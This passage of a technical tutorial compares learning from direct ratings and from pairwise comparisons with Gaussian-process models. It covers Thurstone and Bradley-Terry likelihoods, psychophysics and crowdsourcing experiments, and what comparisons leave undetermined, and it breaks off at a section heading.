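# Learning from comparisons and from direct answers with Gaussian-process models

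## Direct answers, comparisons and Gaussian processes

Much of statistics and machine learning consists of estimating quantities that nobody can observe in full, such as how much a person likes each of a thousand films, how good a job candidate is, or how often a drug harms patients of a given age. The learner, a person or an algorithm, queries a source of answers, often called an oracle in the technical literature. Each query takes time or money, or carries risk. Some queries concern one option alone, and the answer is a direct observation, such as a measured outcome, a star rating or a thumbs-up. Other queries ask which of two options is higher on some quantity, and the answer is a comparison. Psychologists have modelled comparisons since the 1920s. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model*, list uses that range from chess and wine tasting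 to the development of large language models.

A Gaussian process is a probability model for an unknown function, and it can learn from both direct answers and comparisons. Researchers disagree about which to ask for. Some of that disagreement concerns people and costs, and some comes from using the word "comparison" for two very different things.

### Four kinds of answer

Suppose a doctor must choose between two treatments without knowing how likely each is to cause an adverse effect. The true probabilities are 0.5 for treatment A and 0.3 for treatment B. In *Active Learning for Decision-Making from Imbalanced Observational Data*, Sundin, Schulam and colleagues (2019) studied this kind of choice with simulated patients. The doctor might get any of four kinds of answer.

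- An outcome in one patient. Somebody takes A and either suffers the effect or does not.
- An estimate of one probability. Somebody who knows the treatment puts a number on its risk, "about 45%", say. Ratings on a scale belong here too, because they also report a level, with whatever error and personal habit the rater brings to it.
- A comparison of two patients' outcomes. One patient takes A, another takes B, and the doctor learns which of them fared worse. Only the patient on A suffers the effect in 0.5 × 0.7 = 35% of such pairs, and only the patient on B in 0.3 × 0.5 = 15%. In the remaining half the two fare alike.
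- A comparison of the two probabilities. A source reports which treatment carries the higher risk. If the source makes no errors, the answer is "A" every time.

A small calculation shows how unequal these answers are. Suppose the doctor knows that one treatment has a risk of 0.5 and the other 0.3, but not which is which. A blind guess is then right half the time. The table gives the chance of identifying the safer treatment after a single answer.

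| Answer | What the doctor hears | Chance of naming the safer treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome in one patient | yes or no | 60% |
| Estimate of one probability | a number | 84% |
| Comparison of two patients' outcomes | A worse, B worse, or no difference | 60% |
| Comparison of the two probabilities | A higher or B higher | 100% |

The first figure is the average of two cases. A doctor who concludes that A is riskier whenever the patient on A suffers the effect is right 50% of the time if A is riskier and 70% of the time if it is safer. The 84% figure applies when estimates scatter around the truth with a standard deviation of 0.1; with twice that scatter, it drops to 69%. Comparing two patients gives the right answer 70% of the time when their outcomes differ and 50% of the time when they do not, which again averages 60% but requires a second patient.

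The 100% in the last row is due more to the source than to the form of the question. A source that can tell which probability is higher has, in effect, already seen a great many patients. A doctor who only counted adverse effects would need about 31 patients on each treatment to be right 95% of the time.

A comparison of probabilities teaches more than a direct observation of one patient's outcome, but on these numbers a comparison of outcomes does not teach more than a decent estimate. Much of the dispute over whether comparisons teach more than direct observations depends on which of these a writer means, and a single paper can use both meanings. Sundin and colleagues describe their comparison in one place as a possibly mistaken judgment between two outcomes for the same person, and in another as a comparison of expected outcomes. Their experiment used the latter, asking which treatment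 had the lower probability of harm.

### The latent function and its prior

All four answers depend on an unseen, or latent, function f(x), where x describes an option, such as a treatment given to a patient of a certain age or a film with certain features. For a risk p, it is convenient to let f be the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), because log-odds can take any value while probabilities must stay between 0 and 1. A risk of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, and a risk of 0.3 has log-odds of about −0.85.

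Learning then follows Bayes' theorem. The learner starts with a prior, a probability distribution over f before any answer arrives. The likelihood gives the probability of an answer for given values of f. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling gives the posterior, the distribution over f given the answer. Each further answer adds another likelihood factor to the product.

Since f is a whole function and not a single number, the prior has to be a distribution over functions. A Gaussian process supplies one. Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, the standard textbook, define it as a collection of random variables of which any finite number have a joint Gaussian distribution. Pick any ten ages, and the ten values of f at those ages follow a ten-dimensional bell curve. Two ingredients fix the process completely: a mean function, usually zero,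 and a kernel k(x, x′), which gives the covariance between the values of f at two inputs. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel,

k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²).

The kernel equals 1 when the two inputs coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. This encodes the assumption that nearby inputs have similar values. The length-scale ℓ sets how close inputs must be to count as nearby.

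Take treatment B, let x be the patient's age, and set ℓ to 10 years. Before any answer the model's mean log-odds are 0 at every age, with a standard deviation of 1, so its central guess is a risk of 0.5 for everyone. Now an expert estimates the risk at 0.3 for patients aged 50. Call the log-odds of that estimate y = −0.85, and let the expert's error have a standard deviation of σ = 0.5. For a single observation, the prediction formulas in the chapter *Regression* of the same textbook reduce to

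mean at x = k(x, 50) · y / (1 + σ²), variance at x = 1 − k(x, 50)² / (1 + σ²).

| Age | Covariance with age 50 | Mean log-odds | Standard deviation | Risk at that mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.00 | −0.68 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| 60 | 0.61 | −0.41 | 0.84 | 0.40 |
| 70 | 0.14 | −0.09 | 0.99 | 0.48 |
| 80 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

At age 50, the model's estimate moves most of the way to the expert's figure, but not all the way, because the expert may be wrong. At 60, it moves about half as far and remains much less certain. By 80, the answer has no effect. The variance formula does not contain the expert's answer, y, so with numerical answers of this type a learner can calculate, before asking a question, how much uncertainty the answer will remove.

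The example took the length-scale as given. In practice, learners usually estimate it, together with the noise level, by maximising the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the data averaged over all the functions that the prior allows. To show how the length-scale affects the fit, Rasmussen and Williams generated data with a length-scale of 1 and a noise level of 0.1, then fitted them with the wrong length-scales. With a length-scale of 0.3, the estimated noise level fell to 0.00005, and the fitted function followed every small variation in the data. With a length-scale of 3, the estimated noise level rose to 0.89, and most of the variation was treated as noise. The marginal likelihood was clearly higher for the true settings than for either of these fits.

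### From the latent function to an answer

Each kind of answer needs its own likelihood. The usual choice for numerical answers is Gaussian, where the answer equals f(x) plus a normally distributed error, as with the expert above.

A yes-or-no answer needs one more step, because f can be any number but a probability must lie between 0 and 1. A link function maps f to that range, and the answer is then a Bernoulli variable with that probability of "yes". Neal (2011), in lecture notes from the University of Toronto, uses the logistic link, 1 / (1 + exp(−f(x))), which turns log-odds of −0.85 back into a risk of 0.3. The main alternative is the probit link, which uses the normal distribution function Φ instead. Neal (1997) had already fitted Gaussian-process models with both links by sampling the latent values.

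The likelihood for comparisons goes back to Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, published in 1927. Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, began from the fact that people contradict themselves: shown the same two handwriting samples on different days, an observer will not always prefer the same one. He inferred that the impression an object makes fluctuates, and he defined the psychological scale so that the fluctuations follow a normal curve. An observer prefers whichever object makes the stronger impression at that moment. If objects 1 and 2 have scale values S₁ and S₂, their impressions have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, and r is the correlation between the fluctuations, then

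S₁ − S₂ = z · √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂),

where z is the point on the standard normal curve that matches the observed share of preferences for object 1. In Thurstone's simplest case the fluctuations are independent and equal in size, and the distance becomes 1.414 z in units of their common standard deviation. If observers prefer the first object 70% of the time, z is 0.52 and the two objects lie 0.74 units apart.

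Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, brought the same idea into the Gaussian-process model. They started from an ideal judge who always picks the option with the higher latent value, then added independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to each of the two values. The difference between the two noise terms has variance 2σ², so the probability of preferring a to b is

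Φ((f(a) − f(b)) / √2σ).

As σ shrinks to zero, the curve becomes the ideal judge's step again, which is the error-free comparison of two probabilities in the treatment example.

The Bradley-Terry model replaces the normal curve with a logistic one. It gives each option a positive strength π and sets the probability that i beats j at πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ), which is the logistic function of the difference between their log-strengths. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952. According to Hamilton and colleagues, they had independently rediscovered a model that Ernst Zermelo devised for chess in 1928. In *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026) trace the difference between the two models to the noise on the latent values. Gaussian noise produces the probit curve, and Gumbel noise, which is skewed, produces the logistic one.

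The choice between Bradley-Terry and Thurstone makes little difference in practice. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time. Bradley-Terry multiplies the odds, (7/3)², and predicts that A beats C 84.5% of the time. Thurstone's simplest case adds the distances and predicts 85.3%. Telling the two models apart would take thousands of comparisons.

The treatment example yields the Bradley-Terry model without any assumptions about psychology. Among pairs of patients whose outcomes differ, the patient on A fares worse 35 times for every 15 times the patient on B does. Those odds of 7 to 3 equal exp(f(A) − f(B)) when f is the log-odds of harm. A comparison of two outcomes, with ties set aside, therefore follows Bradley-Terry exactly, and its noise comes from chance in individual patients' outcomes. In a comparison of two probabilities, the only noise is the source's error,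 which could be large or zero. The same formula can apply in both cases even when the noise level differs enormously, which makes an answer much more informative in one case than in the other.

Judgments of taste have no outside standard of correctness, so Thurstone's *Three Psychophysical Laws* uses the proportions of similar judgments in its law, not of correct ones. The question of which of two treatments carries the higher risk does have a right answer, even if nobody knows it.

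A single comparison changes the posterior differently from a single numerical answer. Suppose the log-odds of harm under A and B are independent, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a source with σ = 0.5 reports that A is riskier. The mean for A rises to 0.50 and the mean for B falls to −0.50, which correspond to risks of 0.62 and 0.38. Both standard deviations shrink to 0.86. The uncertainty in the sum of the two log-odds does not change, because the comparison gives information only about their difference.

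Comparisons also make the mathematics harder. When numerical answers have Gaussian noise, the posterior is again a Gaussian process, and matrix formulas give it exactly. With comparisons, the posterior is no longer a Gaussian process, even when the length-scale and noise are known. *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data* (2026), a paper on tuning control systems, names the two usual ways to approximate it. The Laplace approximation, which Chu and Ghahramani used, fits a Gaussian around the posterior's peak. Markov chain Monte Carlo draws a large sample from the posterior itself.

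*Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) treats a direct answer, such as a thumbs-up, as a comparison between the item and a hidden threshold in the evaluator's mind. The likelihoods for direct answers and comparisons are identical except that the threshold replaces the second item and each type of answer has its own precision. Both types depend on the same latent utilities, so one posterior can combine them.

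### Three views

Three positions on what to ask have supporters.

1. Prefer comparisons, because people judge differences more reliably than levels and do not have to agree on what a "7 out of 10" means.
2. Prefer direct answers, because they are often cheaper and only they say how good or how risky an option is, which no amount of ranking can reveal.
3. Use both, because each supplies what the other lacks and a single latent function can hold the two together.

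Goldberger and Rudi hold the third view for the task of picking the best few candidates from a large pool. A first rough sorting of 100 candidates needs only 100 ratings, while comparing every pair would take 4,950 comparisons, many of them useless, such as the one between the two worst candidates. Once the front-runners are known, comparisons separate them better than further ratings would.

The three views differ on whether a source making a comparison knows a pair of outcomes or the quantities behind them, how noisy each kind of answer is when real people give it, and what it takes to collect. The learner's purpose also matters, because choosing the safer of two treatments requires only the sign of the difference in their safety, while deciding whether either is safe enough requires knowing its level of safety. The advantage of comparisons may also depend on how well the learner chooses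 the pairs.

The third view assumes that ratings and comparisons reflect one latent function. This assumption can fail in simple ways. In *Mixed Likelihood Variational Gaussian Processes* (2025), people chose between two options and then rated their confidence in the choice. That rating reflects the size of the gap between the options, |f(x₁) − f(x₂)|, so a model that treated it as a direct answer about the value of either option would learn the wrong function.

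## The argument that people judge differences better than levels

Supporters of comparisons point out that people use rating scales differently. Two viewers who liked a film equally may give it a seven and a five, and the same viewer may rate more harshly at some times than at others. Asking which of two films was better avoids this problem.

Many supporters also hold that people perceive differences directly but have to reconstruct levels, so comparisons contain less error even when the same careful person answers both kinds of question. They expect comparing to be quicker too. The point about sevens is simple algebra, but the other two claims need experimental evidence.

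### Offsets cancel, and a stretched scale keeps its order

Suppose rater u gives option i the score

rᵤᵢ = aᵤ f(i) + bᵤ + eᵤᵢ.

Here f(i) is the latent value, bᵤ is the rater's offset (generous or harsh), aᵤ is a positive stretch (how much of the scale the rater uses) and eᵤᵢ is a momentary error. Subtracting one of the rater's scores from another gives

rᵤᵢ − rᵤⱼ = aᵤ (f(i) − f(j)) + eᵤᵢ − eᵤⱼ.

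Subtracting one of a rater's scores from another cancels the rater's offset. The stretch still multiplies the difference, but because it is positive, it doesn't change the sign. Apart from errors, the rater therefore puts the items in their true order. The order would also be preserved if the rater distorted the scale by any other increasing function.

In the following example, Ann rates every film two points above its true value, and Ben halves the true value and adds one. Each has seen only two of the three films.

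| Film | True value | Ann's score | Ben's score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | not seen | 7 |
| B | 6 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| C | 7 | not seen | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The averages put the films in the reverse of the right order. If Ann and Ben had been asked which film was better, Ann would have picked B over A and Ben would have picked C over B, and those two answers give the right order.

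Part of this advantage comes from having the same person judge both items, rather than from asking for a comparison. Ann's two scores also put B above A, and if the data record which scores are Ann's, a learner can subtract one from the other to cancel her offset. A Gaussian-process model can treat each rater's offset as one more unknown with a Gaussian prior. Suppose offsets vary between raters with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, momentary errors have a standard deviation of 1 point, and two films truly differ by one point. Scores from two different raters then put the films in the right order 65% of the time, compared with 76% for scores from a single rater. Larger offsets would lower the first figure but would not change the second.

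Comparisons therefore help most against rater offsets when each rater gives only one or two answers, or when a rater's offset drifts between scores. Any further advantage must come from people making smaller errors when they compare than when they score.

### Do people perceive levels at all?

In 1956 the psychologist George Miller drew attention to how poorly people identify tones, tastes and line lengths on their own. In an absolute identification task, a participant might hear tones from a set of ten, numbered from lowest to highest pitch, and have to name each by its number as it is played. People do badly at this even when they can tell any two neighbouring tones apart without error.

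Stewart, Brown and Chater (2005), in *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment*, collected measurements of how badly people identify stimuli presented one at a time. Naming N equally likely tones perfectly would convey log₂ N bits of information. For pitch, people level off at between 1.6 and 2.3 bits however many tones are in the set, and 2.3 bits corresponds to naming about five tones perfectly. The limit for saltiness is 1.7 bits. Wider spacing hardly helps, as experimenters found when they spread a set of tones from 420–563 Hz to 363–652 Hz. If the ear were the limit, the wider gaps should have made the task easier.

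Stewart and colleagues proposed that people judge how far the current tone is from the previous one, rather than consulting a stored scale. People then add that difference to the previous correct answer, which the experimenter has just told them. If the last tone was number 4 and this one sounds three steps higher, they answer 7. Errors arise mainly when people turn the perceived difference into a number.

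Some of the evidence comes from an earlier experiment by Stewart and Chater, in which participants heard sounds at eight loudnesses, each presented at random as either a pure tone or a hiss. A switch from one to the other weakened the influence of the previous sound. Accuracy fell after a switch, as it would if people needed the previous sound as a reference point. If the influence were only a bias on an absolute judgment, accuracy should have risen. In the 2005 study, participants got the direction of the difference between a tone and its predecessor wrong in only 1.2% of responses. People's numerical estimates of magnitude, by contrast, typically vary about a hundred times as much as their threshold discriminations of the same stimuli.

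The theory has since met objections and been revised. Its proposers granted that denying all long-term memory for levels may be too strong, because judgments on one day lean towards the scale that people used the day before. Brown, Marley and Lacouture (2007), in *Is absolute identification always relative?*, objected that people become more accurate after very large jumps from one item to the next, where the model predicts more noise. Stewart (2007), in *Absolute Identification Is Relative*, found the same pattern in three further data sets. He showed that the original model reproduces part of it, and he improved the fit by letting people sometimes use the item before last as their reference. He noted that if any earlier item can serve this way, the model contains long-term memory for levels, and the relative and absolute theories become two ends of a continuum. Stewart and Matthews (2009),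 in *Relative judgment and knowledge of the category structure*, accepted that for unevenly spaced items people need long-term knowledge of how the categories are laid out, though not a direct link from each magnitude to its label.

The most direct test went against the theory. In *Relative judgement is relatively difficult*, Guest, Adelman and Kent (2016) asked people to report the size of the jump from one line length to the next. People did this poorly, and their accuracy varied with jump size quite differently than their accuracy at naming lines did. Guest and colleagues concluded that people name a line by matching it to remembered examples.

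This result is stronger evidence against the theory than against using comparisons, because the participants had to judge the size of the jump, whereas a comparison requires only its direction. The debate began with the finding that people are better at telling two tones apart than at naming one of them, and that finding holds whichever theory explains it. A more serious worry is that tones and lines vary in only one respect, whereas two films differ in plot, acting and length. A person comparing films has to weigh these differences against each other, which could make the comparison harder than rating either film.

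### The data-processing objection

One can argue that comparisons cannot teach more than ratings, because anyone who has two ratings can produce a comparison by checking which is higher. The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, states that if Z is computed from Y alone, Z cannot contain more information about an unknown X than Y does. Here X is the true values of two films, Y is their ratings, and Z is the order of those ratings. The order therefore contains at most as much information about the true values as the ratings do, and usually less, because it discards the size of the gap.

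The theorem applies only if the comparison is a function of the ratings. Suppose a person's scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of one point, and two films differ by one point. The two scores give the right order 76% of the time. If the same person looks at both films together and the error in the judged difference has a standard deviation of 0.7, the direct comparison is right 92% of the time. The comparison is a second, less noisy judgment, so it can't be calculated from the two scores.

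So the objection holds for data already collected, and a learner who has ratings should not keep only their order. For a learner who has yet to ask, whether the objection holds depends on whether people compare items by rating each one in their heads and then subtracting. If they do, the two errors should match.

### Seven tasks on Mechanical Turk

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested this on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They ran seven tasks with 100 workers each and randomly assigned every worker to a rating or a comparison version. In the rating version, workers typed a number for each item, such as the distance between two cities in miles, the age of a person in a photograph or the number of spelling mistakes in a paragraph. In the comparison version, they saw the items in pairs and picked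 the one with the larger number. Each worker earned 20 cents, could do a task only once and needed a good record on the site.

To measure both versions the same way, Shah and colleagues turned the ratings into comparisons by checking which of a worker's consecutive answers was higher, counting a tie as half an error. Five tasks had correct answers, but those on product taglines and the relevance of search results did not, so for them "error" means the share of answers that disagreed with one another.

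Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) printed a revised table of the published figures in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, and the journal version, with the running title *Topology-dependent Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, repeats it. Each cell below gives the figure for comparing, then the figure for rating. Times are medians for the whole task, in seconds.

| Task | Items | Error, 2014 | Error, revised | Time, 2014 | Time, revised |
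|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of circles | 25 | 6% / 18% | 6% / 17% | 98 / 181 | 98 / 181 |
| Age from photographs | 10 | 13% / 17% | 13% / 17% | 31 / 70 | 31 / 70 |
| Distance between cities | 16 | 17% / 46% | 17% / 20% | 84 / 305 | 84 / 144 |
| Spelling mistakes | 8 | 40% / 46% | 40% / 42% | 144 / 525 | 316 / 525 |
| Pitch of piano notes | 10 | 20% / 31% | 20% / 29% | 66 / 134 | 66 / 134 |
| Product taglines | 10 | 29% / 31% | 44% / 42% | 251 / 342 | 251 / 342 |
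| Relevance of search results | 20 | 22% / 27% | 31% / 35% | 105 / 185 | 105 / 185 |

In the 2014 version, comparisons had a lower error than ratings on all seven tasks. The most striking difference was on distances, where the error was 17% for comparisons and 46% for ratings. In the revision, that gap shrank to three percentage points, and ratings had a slightly lower error on taglines. The text around the revised table does not explain the changes.

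The revised table still supports the claim that people do not compare two items by first rating each one. Ratings were compared only within each worker, so constant offsets had already cancelled, but the converted ratings still contained clearly more errors than the direct comparisons for circles and piano notes. The spelling data are too limited to support a conclusion, and a gap of two percentage points could easily be chance. Around 50 workers rated eight paragraphs each, which gives about 350 consecutive pairs and a standard error of at least 2.5 percentage points for the converted ratings alone.

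Comparisons can have lower error in this table even if one comparison is noisier than one rating, because each converted answer uses two ratings. If a single rating has noise σ_c, the difference between two has noise √2σ_c. In the 2015 text, the experiments are grounds for assuming that a comparison's noise σ is smaller than σ_c. The journal version corrects this to the weaker σ < √2σ_c. If every pair in a task were equally far apart, the circle results would make σ about 0.87 times σ_c, and the age results would make it about 1.2 times σ_c. So for ages, comparisons gave the better order even though a single comparison was probably noisier than a single rating.

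Comparing took less time on every task, with ratings taking between 1.4 and 2.3 times as long in the revised figures, but this may not show that a single comparison is quicker than a single rating. The times are for the whole task, and the description of the experiments omits how many pairs each worker saw. If each item appeared in just one pair, a worker in the comparison version gave half as many answers. Five comparisons of taglines in 251 seconds would then take 50 seconds each, against 34 seconds for each rating. For piano notes, both formats would take about 13 seconds an answer.

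### What five workers per format could recover

A learner usually wants good estimates rather than a low error rate in the raw answers. Shah and colleagues therefore drew five workers at random from each format and fitted a Thurstone model to the comparisons and a Gaussian-noise model to the ratings. They repeated this 100 times for the three tasks that allowed it. They rescaled the true values and the estimates to a common range before measuring the squared error. They also computed Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

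| Task | Squared error, comparing | Squared error, rating | Tau, comparing | Tau, rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 0.358 | 0.350 | 0.277 | 0.129 |
| Distance between cities | 0.168 | 0.330 | 0.547 | 0.085 |
| Pitch of piano notes | 0.444 | 0.508 | 0.513 | 0.304 |

Comparisons did better than ratings on order every time. For spelling, ratings had the lower squared error, but the difference was only 0.008 and the journal version gives uncertainties of 0.035 and 0.045 for the two averages, so it is fairer to call that result a tie.

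These estimates stayed the same when the raw error rates were revised, and for distances the two are now hard to reconcile. A worker who puts 80% of pairs in the right order has a tau of about 0.6, and averaging five such workers would normally raise it, but the tau for the ratings was only 0.085. The estimates may correspond to the original 46% error rate rather than the revised 20%. Or a few workers may have typed such large distances that they dominated the average, even though their own answers were in a sensible order. The error would then come from how those workers stretched the scale, which is the problem supporters of comparisons warn about.

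The journal version also proves that error shrinks at the same rate for comparisons and direct answers as answers accumulate, so the choice between them depends on the noise and the range of the true values.

### When nobody knows where a rater's threshold lies

Offsets do the most harm when the scale is coarse, as with a thumbs-up that each person gives only above a hidden threshold. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser, 2025) analyses how much harder learning becomes when the learner doesn't know where each person's threshold lies. In the paper's model, every item has a score between 0 and 1, and users approve an item exactly when its score exceeds their own threshold. Users make no errors and agree on the order of the items, so they differ only in how strict they are.

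A user can separate two items only if that user's threshold falls between them. If thresholds are spread evenly, the chance that one does equals the gap g between the two scores, so the learner needs 1/g users on average. For two items placed at random, g has density 2(1 − g), and the average of 1/g is the integral of 2(1 − g)/g from 0 to 1, which is infinite because very small gaps are too common. A perfect ranking therefore takes an infinite number of users on average, even for two items.

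An almost perfect ranking is possible but takes many users. Villemaud and colleagues measured the remaining uncertainty by taking the two most different rankings consistent with the answers and adding up how many places each item moves between them. When users far outnumber items, this total is about 2n²/m for n items and m users, provided that scores and thresholds have the same distribution. With 100 items, the total is 20 for 1,000 users and 2 for 10,000 users, equivalent to one pair of neighbours still in doubt. With error-free comparisons, one person could rank the 100 items completely by answering fewer than 600 questions chosen by a sorting algorithm.

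The learner needs twice as many users if nearly all the items lie in the top half of the scale while the thresholds cover the whole scale. Film sites and shops face a similar mismatch, since most of the items they want to rank are decent.

The result isolates the effect of unknown thresholds, but it overstates the advantage of comparisons. Nearly equal pairs take the most data to order, and the model assumes that anyone can order them without error. Under Thurstone's model, answers about two nearly equal items are close to coin tosses, and the number of repeated comparisons needed to separate them grows as 1/g², where g is the gap between them. Noise would also make approvals less informative, so unknown thresholds would still increase the number of answers needed, but a ratio of 600 to 10,000 is unlikely with real people. If the learner needs only a rough ranking, with each item a few places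 from its true rank on average, about as many users as items are enough.

### Newer studies with human raters

Most recent experiments favour comparisons, but most are small. In the broadest, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), art experts judged three categories of painting on five dimensions under matched rating and comparison protocols. Kendall's W, which measures agreement among rankings from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and dimension, and in all 15 when the calculation used a reference built from the experts' ratings. The gap was widest for overall quality and for conception, and narrowest for colour.

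Experts can agree on the wrong answer, so agreement is limited as evidence. Raw agreement also favours comparisons over ratings, because two people who answer at random agree on half of all comparisons but on only a fifth of ratings on a five-point scale. Kendall's W avoids this problem because it works with rankings.

Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, had eight people judge how well captions matched images. Comparisons took less time on average than ratings and produced more agreement, though eight people are too few to settle whether comparisons are faster. In the same paper, however, a model trained on ratings ranked captions slightly better than one trained on the same number of comparisons, with Kendall correlations of 0.812 and 0.804.

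The clearest mixed result is in *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026), where five people judged the beauty of paintings and how much they liked them. Comparing was much faster than rating in all four conditions, and Minni and colleagues put the average time saving at 60%. Which method was more reliable depended on the person. On the beauty of abstract paintings, one rater's agreement score was 0.760 with comparisons and 0.407 with ratings, but other raters had higher agreement with ratings. Comparisons can therefore be better on average but worse for some people.

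The time advantage may also depend on how long it takes to look at an option. People can take in two paintings on one screen at a glance, but to compare two essays or videos they have to remember the first while reading or watching the second. Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, list this among the drawbacks of comparisons and expect people to provide fewer of them as a result. In their reading of the literature, most published findings favour comparisons, and they know of only one paper that argues the opposite. They also suggest that the extra effort can be worthwhile. Almost anyone can rate a piece of climate denial as harmful at a glance, but choosing between two good explanations of climate change takes thought, and the choice gives the learner information that two top ratings would not.

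## What comparisons leave undetermined, and the argument for direct answers

Even if someone with unlimited time ranked a thousand films by comparing them without error, the ranking would not show whether even the best one is worth watching. Supporters of direct answers base their argument on this limitation. They add that the size of a numerical rating may help a learner even when raters use the scale in very different ways.

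### Two changes that no comparison can detect

Under Thurstone's model, the probability of preferring a to b is Φ((f(a) − f(b)) / √2σ). If a constant c is added to f everywhere, it cancels:

(f(a) + c) − (f(b) + c) = f(a) − f(b).

If f and the noise scale σ are both multiplied by a positive number k, that cancels too:

(k f(a) − k f(b)) / √2kσ = (f(a) − f(b)) / √2σ.

Neither change affects the probability of any possible comparison, so even unlimited comparisons cannot identify the level or units of f. The same algebra applies to the Bradley-Terry model. Learners usually fix the units by setting σ to 1, which expresses every gap as a multiple of the noise, but no such convention can give f a meaningful level.

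Ratings share part of this problem. If a rating is a comparison with a hidden threshold, as in the models of Goldberger and Rudi and of Fageot and colleagues, raising every score and the threshold by the same amount changes no probability. A thumbs-up therefore shows only that an item lies above the rater's threshold, which helps a learner who knows what that threshold means. Measured outcomes are firmer direct answers because their scale needs no interpreting. For example, if 3 in 10 patients on a treatment suffer an adverse effect, the risk is about 30%.

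### Comparing treatments within each patient

Let f(x, t) be the log-odds of harm for a patient of age x on treatment t, and suppose that every comparison sets A against B for patients of the same age. The probability of each answer depends only on f(x, A) − f(x, B), so adding any function of age b(x) to both log-odds changes none of these probabilities. The comparisons therefore leave a whole curve undetermined, the patients' baseline risk at each age, rather than a single constant.

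| Age | Risk on A | Risk on B | A fares worse, among pairs that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5% | 2.2% | 70% |
| 60 | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| 80 | 90% | 79% | 70% |

A doctor with unlimited comparisons of this kind would learn that B is safer at every age. A hospital that requires treatments to have a risk below 10% should give B only to the 40-year-olds, but the doctor could not learn this from the comparisons, or even that the 80-year-olds are at greater risk than the 40-year-olds. The manual for the statistics program Stata gives the same rule for models of choice: with two options, a trait of the person choosing gets only one coefficient, for its effect on the gap between the options.

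A Gaussian-process model would still report a risk for each treatment, because its prior supplies the missing level. With independent priors on the log-odds, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, it would put the risks at 60% and 40% for every age in the table. The standard deviation of each log-odds would not fall below 0.71 however many comparisons were added, so a user who checks the uncertainty will see that the level is a guess.

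Even with ties recorded, comparisons can't always distinguish high risks from low ones. Risks of 70% and 50% would produce the same shares of "A worse", "B worse" and ties as the 60-year-olds' risks of 50% and 30%. For the 40-year-olds in the table, 93% of pairs are ties, but the same would be true if the two treatments harmed 98% and 95% of patients. The doctor would need to know whether the tied patients were both well or both ill, which requires observing their outcomes directly.

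A comparison across ages would recover part of the missing curve. If the doctor asked whether a 40-year-old or an 80-year-old on A was more likely to come to harm, the answers would show how baseline risk varies with age, and only one constant would remain unknown.

Health economists face the same problem when they value states of illness. They often ask people which of two health states is better, because such questions are fairly simple, but the answers give only relative distances. To decide whether a treatment is worth its cost, economists need a scale on which 0 means dead and 1 means full health. *Prognostic Information on Progression to Dementia* set the level with time trade-off questions, which ask people to weigh a shorter life in full health against a longer one in illness. These questions are harder and take more time. *Estimating a Preference-Based Value Set for the Mental Health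 Quality of Life* instead added length of life to the states being compared. Comparisons can therefore fix a level when the options include a reference point with an agreed value. Researchers also study which reference to use. Shah, Ramos-Goñi and colleagues (2020) compared four methods in *An exploration of methods for obtaining 0 = dead anchors*. Pullenayegum, Jonker and colleagues (2025), in *Immediate Death*, surveyed 970 people in Trinidad and Tobago to see which approach agreed best with time trade-off.

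### Distances from noise

Errors in people's judgments help us learn the distances between options, which are a separate matter from the level. If nobody ever makes a mistake, films with values of 1, 2 and 3 produce the same answers as films with values of 1, 2 and 100, and any increasing transformation of f would fit equally well. If judgments are noisy, with σ = 1, people prefer the third film to the second 76% of the time when the third has a value of 3, and practically always when it has a value of 100, so we can infer the gap from the share of contradictory answers.

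Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what comparisons determine about reward functions, which assign a number to each step an automated agent takes. With logistic noise, unlimited comparisons of all possible stretches of behaviour determine the reward of every possible step, including its level, because one of the stretches is empty and has a total reward of zero by definition. Without noise, the same comparisons may reveal little more than the order of the stretches.

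Knowing only how someone ranks the outcomes can be too little even to choose the best action. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example. A safe action always earns 0. A risky action wins some amount half the time and loses 10 the other half. Everyone prefers the win to the safe outcome and the safe outcome to the loss, whatever the size of the win. But the risky action averages 0.5 if the win is 11 and −0.5 if it is 9, so the best action depends on the size of the win.

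Because people's choices are noisy, their frequencies can in principle show whether the win is 11 or 9. If people follow the logistic model in these units, they will choose the safe outcome over the win about once in 60,000 comparisons when the win is 11 and about once in 8,100 when it is 9. Nobody will collect that much data on one pair. The difference would be easier to detect if people's judgments were ten times noisier, because they would then choose the win 75% of the time in the first case and 71% in the second. Even then, it would take about 2,800 comparisons of the win with the safe outcome, and as many of the safe outcome with the loss, to get the right answer 95% of the time.

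All of this assumes that the learner has the right noise model. Skalse and colleagues caution that their result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise, and that many other kinds of noise would not reveal distances in this way.

### When some pairs are harder to judge

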